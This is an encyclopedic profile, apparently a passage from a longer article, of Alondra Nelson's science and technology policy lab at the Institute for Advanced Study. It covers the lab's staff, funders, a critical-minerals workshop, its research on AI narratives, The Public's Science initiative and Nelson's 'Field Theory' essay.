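### Staff, affiliates and Members

Nelson heads the lab as its principal investigator. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Affiliates* lists ten other people. Five have posts in the lab: the research associates Marc Aidinoff and Marie-Therese Png, the global affairs and technology adviser Tatiana Carayannis, the Civic Science Fellow Christine Custis and the academic assistant Nicholas Collins. The other five (Ulla Berg, Hannah Bloch-Wehba, Ellie Hisama, Brian Jordan Jefferson and Nahoko Kameo) are visiting Members of the School of Social Science.

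Aidinoff, a historian, was chief of staff at OSTP from 2021 to 2023 and then came to the School to write a book on the computerisation of the US welfare state, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Marc Aidinoff*. The Institute's *Social Science Working Together in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* dates the research post to 2023–25, and Harvard University's *Marc Aidinoff* now lists Aidinoff as an assistant professor there. The list of affiliates may therefore be out of date, although another Harvard biography still connects Aidinoff with the lab.

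Custis was a research associate at the School in 2023–24 and later joined the team for The Public's Science, the lab's project on research policy. The lab advertised for a Civic Science Fellow to work on that project in 2026. Custis may have taken that post or held an earlier fellowship with the same title. Carayannis and Png were working with the lab by June 2025, when it held a workshop based on research they had begun with Nelson.

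The Institute does not explain what makes a Member an affiliate. It also describes Annelise Riles and Shobita Parthasarathy as Members, and both attended a lab workshop in December 2025, but neither is on the list.

The lab's projects are equally hard to separate from the School's. A copy of the lab's website menu, stored in June 2025 with the Institute for Advanced Study's *Papers*, has entries for the working group, the AI Democracy Projects and AI and Geopolitics, but also for three of the School's theme seminars, "Science and the State", "Platform" and "Digital (In)Equality". The copy is probably accurate, because the Institute's site has pages that match the entries for affiliates, geopolitics and digital inequality. The lab seems to include most of what Nelson leads, even seminars whose participants the School selects. The Institute's main menu, which appears on its registration page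 *RARE/EARTH* (2025), lists the lab under "Programs", next to a mathematics institute in Park City.

### Funders

The Institute for Advanced Study's *ST&SV Lab* acknowledges nine outside funders: the Alfred P. Sloan, Doris Duke, Ford, Heising-Simons, John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur, Kavli, Rita Allen and Surdna foundations, and Omidyar Network. The Institute also contributes. The acknowledgment doesn't give amounts or purposes, but credits for individual projects show what some of the funders support. Ford and Heising-Simons supported the June 2025 workshop, while Doris Duke, Kavli and Rita Allen support The Public's Science. It is unclear what the other four fund.

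The Dana and Henry Luce foundations also support The Public's Science, but the lab doesn't list them among its funders, perhaps because their money goes to the project's other host, the University of California, Santa Cruz. The Institute's Jonathan M. Nelson Center for Collaborative Research, named after a different Nelson, helped both projects.

The Rita Allen Foundation pays for the fellowship, which the Institute for Advanced Study advertised with a salary of $86,667 a year, or $131,000 in total for 18 months. That salary is the best indication of the size of any grant.

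None of the nine funders is an AI company. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy co-founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, made Nelson a senior fellow of its AI2050 programme in 2026, but the lab does not list it as a funder.

### Digital (In)Equality

Nelson led "Digital (In)Equality", the School's theme seminar for 2025–26. Early research on digital inequality was about the "digital divide", which at first meant not having a personal computer and later meant not having broadband. Scholars worried about people without access and expected networks to free those who had it. But a person with a fast connection can still lose out if, for example, an algorithm ranks their job application badly.

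According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Digital (In)Equality*, the seminar aimed to bring together scholars who study digital inequality and scholars who study attempts to achieve equality by digital means, two groups that usually work apart. Its main question was whether people can still use digital technologies for social mobility and political voice, or whether they are inherently unsuited to activism and new kinds of democratic participation.

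The Institute featured the seminar in its newsletter but does not appear to have announced a joint publication. It may be too early for one, since the special issue from the "Science and the State" seminar came out more than two years after it ended. The School's theme for 2026–27 is "Emerging Forces in Global Political Economy".

### AI and geopolitics

Policy specialists often describe AI as a "stack" of data, chips and cloud computing. The Institute for Advanced Study's *AI and Geopolitics* argues that governance must also cover the inputs to that stack, including water, land and minerals. Many of these inputs come from the Global South. On this view, poorer countries are essential suppliers to the AI industry and should not be treated mainly as late recipients of Northern technology.

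The lab held a public panel on critical minerals and the AI supply chain on 2 June 2025, with Kate Crawford, Howard French, Tamara Kneese and Thea Riofrancos. Nelson's opening remarks, *RARE/EARTH* (2025), described a "hidden architecture" stretching from copper mining in Chile to lithium extraction in Central Africa. The next day, 23 people met for a closed workshop, including academics, journalists and specialists in mining policy. *Workshop on the Geopolitics of Critical Minerals and the AI Supply Chain* (Carayannis, Kane and colleagues, 2025) summarised the discussion that August. It does not attribute views to individuals or claim a consensus, so it is hard to tell how much support any one point had.

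The main lesson participants drew from mining was that disclosure rules achieve little without a way to enforce them. The Democratic Republic of Congo has seen many transparency schemes, yet companies there have often disregarded rights violations to keep their access to minerals. The International Monetary Fund had more leverage when it threatened to suspend a $300 million loan to the country over an undisclosed contract. The lesson also applies to the lab's earlier advice on AI, in which the working group asked developers for a good deal of disclosure but also wanted consequences for unsafe systems.

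Several participants thought that a country that mines minerals gains real leverage only if it also refines them, because it could then charge more for military uses than for public ones. Others replied that generative AI has so many uses that a seller may be unable to separate military uses from public ones.

Some also questioned whether the harms were specific to AI. Mining companies violated land rights and exploited workers long before the current boom, and would probably continue to if it slowed. This is a serious problem for the project because copper and lithium have many other uses, and Carayannis and colleagues give no estimate of AI's share of demand for either. Without that estimate, nobody can say how much conditions at a mine would improve if AI were better governed. The workshop's research agenda does include finding out which minerals AI infrastructure uses and how demand may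 change. It also proposes observatories to monitor data centres, and research on what happens to discarded chips.

### SINAI

One theme of the workshop was "weaponized temporality", the use of urgent predictions about AI to make its expansion seem inevitable. Participants thought such predictions made governments afraid of being left behind and led them to approve infrastructure without asking how much energy it should use.

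The lab studies these predictions in a project called SINAI, short for Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Narratives of AI. A sociotechnical imaginary is a picture of a desirable future that many people share and expect science and technology to bring about. Nelson's collaborators on the project are Carina Albrecht, Yolanda Yujin Zhang and Moira Weigel, who spoke about Amazon's traders during the "Platform" year.

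Nelson described her part of the work at an online event on 22 October 2026, transcribed in *The Edge Dialogues with Dr. Alondra Nelson* (Hendrix and Tucker, 2026). She had spent 18 months reading manifestos about technology and AI. Her first example was "What Happened to the Future", the manifesto of Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that Peter Thiel helped to launch. It describes a 1958 Ford concept car meant to run on a small nuclear reactor, and Arthur C. Clarke's expectation in 1968 that people would soon book flights into space.

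Nelson sees mourning in this, as she does in manifestos generally. In her reading, the firm believes these futures never arrived because people lost their nerve. That explanation leaves out more ordinary reasons, such as the danger of a reactor in a road accident. It also makes caution look like cowardice, which helps an investor who wants fewer rules.

This kind of close reading can show what investors want others to believe. Finding out whether the manifestos change what governments or companies do would take other evidence, such as interviews with officials. SINAI has no known publications yet.

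### The Public's Science

The lab's broadest current project, The Public's Science, is about who should decide what scientists study. Nelson leads the two-year initiative with Jenny Reardon, a sociologist who founded the Science and Justice Research Center at UC Santa Cruz. The Institute for Advanced Study's *The Public's Science* gives the start date as July 2025, while UC Santa Cruz's *'The Public's Science' initiative seeks to reimagine the science research ecosystem* gives December, when more than 40 people met at the Institute. The work probably began in the summer and the December workshop was its first large gathering.

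Nelson and Reardon want to change an arrangement that dates from the end of the Second World War, when the presidential adviser Vannevar Bush argued for federal support of research. The government would pay for science and largely let scientists decide how to spend the money, on the assumption that independent researchers would naturally serve the public. Nelson doubts that this was ever true. She and Reardon want the public to share authority over priorities and budgets rather than just be consulted. The "Science and the State" seminar had questioned a similar assumption of Merton's.

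Participants in the December workshop proposed requiring publicly funded drug research to result in affordable medicines and giving communities legal means to oversee research that involves them. They also suggested requiring AI companies to help fund basic research, though some warned that this could give industry too much power.

A harder problem is deciding who the public is. Workshop participants pointed out that it includes supporters of the "Make America Healthy Again" agenda, among them critics of childhood vaccination. Federal officials are now more likely to listen to them than to campaigners on climate change or LGBTQ health. Ordinary people with real power over research may use it in ways that most scientists would regret, but if experts can overrule them, the new arrangement starts to resemble the old one. Participants debated this trade-off but did not resolve it.

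One participant gave an example from the AI industry of participation without power. Some companies invite the public to help align their products with human values, but often this just means polling people about features that are easy to change. The companies still decide how fast to build AI infrastructure.

The project's main planned scholarly product is a special issue of *The ANNALS of the American Academy of Political and Social Science*. Its organisers scheduled it for autumn 2026, when the Institute for Advanced Study still described it as forthcoming. Committees around the country are also meant to draft policy recommendations for a final document, "Towards The Public's Science: The Next Seventy-Five Years".

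The 18-month fellow will spend three quarters of their time on the project, mostly editing, doing research and building a website where people can comment on the proposals. The website will fall short of the project's own standard unless the committees have to act on the comments, because otherwise it will be only consultation.

### "Field Theory"

Nelson set out the thinking behind much of this work in *Field Theory*, an essay published in the journal *Daedalus* on 21 May 2026. Nelson (2026) argues that AI requires social scientists to renew their theories of technology and society, study AI as a subject in its own right, and work out whether and how to use it in their research.

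Nelson draws on three earlier writers for theory. Max Weber described how factories and bureaucracies organised life around calculation, and she sees the same logic in software that tracks warehouse workers. W. E. B. Du Bois found that automation had displaced Black craftspeople, which leads her to ask who benefits from AI and who loses. She takes from Herbert Marcuse the idea that technology can limit what people are able to imagine, as recommendation systems may do now.

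Nelson doesn't think these theories are sufficient. AI systems can behave in ways their developers did not expect, and their effects spread from one part of life to another, as when a credit score affects someone's chances of getting a home or a job. They are also hard to inspect, and she attributes much of this to companies choosing to keep their systems closed because it is profitable.

The essay's central claim about AI is that institutions, markets and political struggles shape what it does, rather than AI acting on society from outside. She cites work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who found that automation affects wages and employment differently depending on whether it takes over expert or inexpert tasks. Such studies are good evidence that the effects of AI vary, but weaker evidence about how much control a society has over those effects, since competition between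 firms or countries could leave little room for choice.

Nelson's most provocative claim is that there is a strong case for social scientists to "refuse proprietary AI models entirely", although she accepts that AI can help researchers find patterns in more text than any team could read. A company can change its model without warning, withdraw access or raise the price, and it rarely discloses the training data. Other researchers may therefore be unable to check a result that depends on the model.

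Her objection is to relying on a commercial model as a research tool, for example to classify interviews. It doesn't apply to the election tests, in which Nelson, Angwin and Palta questioned five widely used chatbots, because the chatbots were what they were studying.

A complete refusal might still leave researchers with few models to choose from, and some would have to use a worse tool. Nelson's idea of an open alternative includes transparent training data and governance, so a model whose developer has published only the weights would not qualify. Social scientists have also relied on companies before. Nelson once joined colleagues in *Science* in calling for research on the traces people leave on commercial services, though with warnings about privacy and distortion. A milder rule would let researchers use a closed model if they compared its results with those of established methods and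 other models. Nelson recommends such checks as well, and they would catch many errors, but they would not help a later researcher repeat a study after the company had withdrawn the model.

### The aims in October 2026

When Justin Hendrix introduced Nelson at the October 2026 event, he used the Institute's current description of the lab almost word for word. The lab examines new science and technology "where they meet the frustration and fulfillment of civil, political, and social rights". Its current work covers the politics and economics of AI, democratic control of research, and the combined effects of algorithmic systems.

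The early 2024 statement listed example subjects, from genomics to space exploration. The new version that the lab printed in the minerals report in August 2025 omitted the list. It also added "frustration" to the "fulfillment" of citizenship, which suits a lab that had documented how chatbots can mislead voters. Within the next 14 months, the lab changed "citizenship" to "rights". This may be a small change, since Marshall defined each kind of citizenship largely by the rights that go with it.

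The Public's Science clearly belongs to the work on democratic control of research, and the minerals project fits the work on the politics and economics of AI. No project is obviously about the combined effects of algorithmic systems. The closest match is *Auditing AI* (MIT Press, April 2026), a book Nelson wrote with the Marquand House Collective, but the Institute does not present it as the lab's work.
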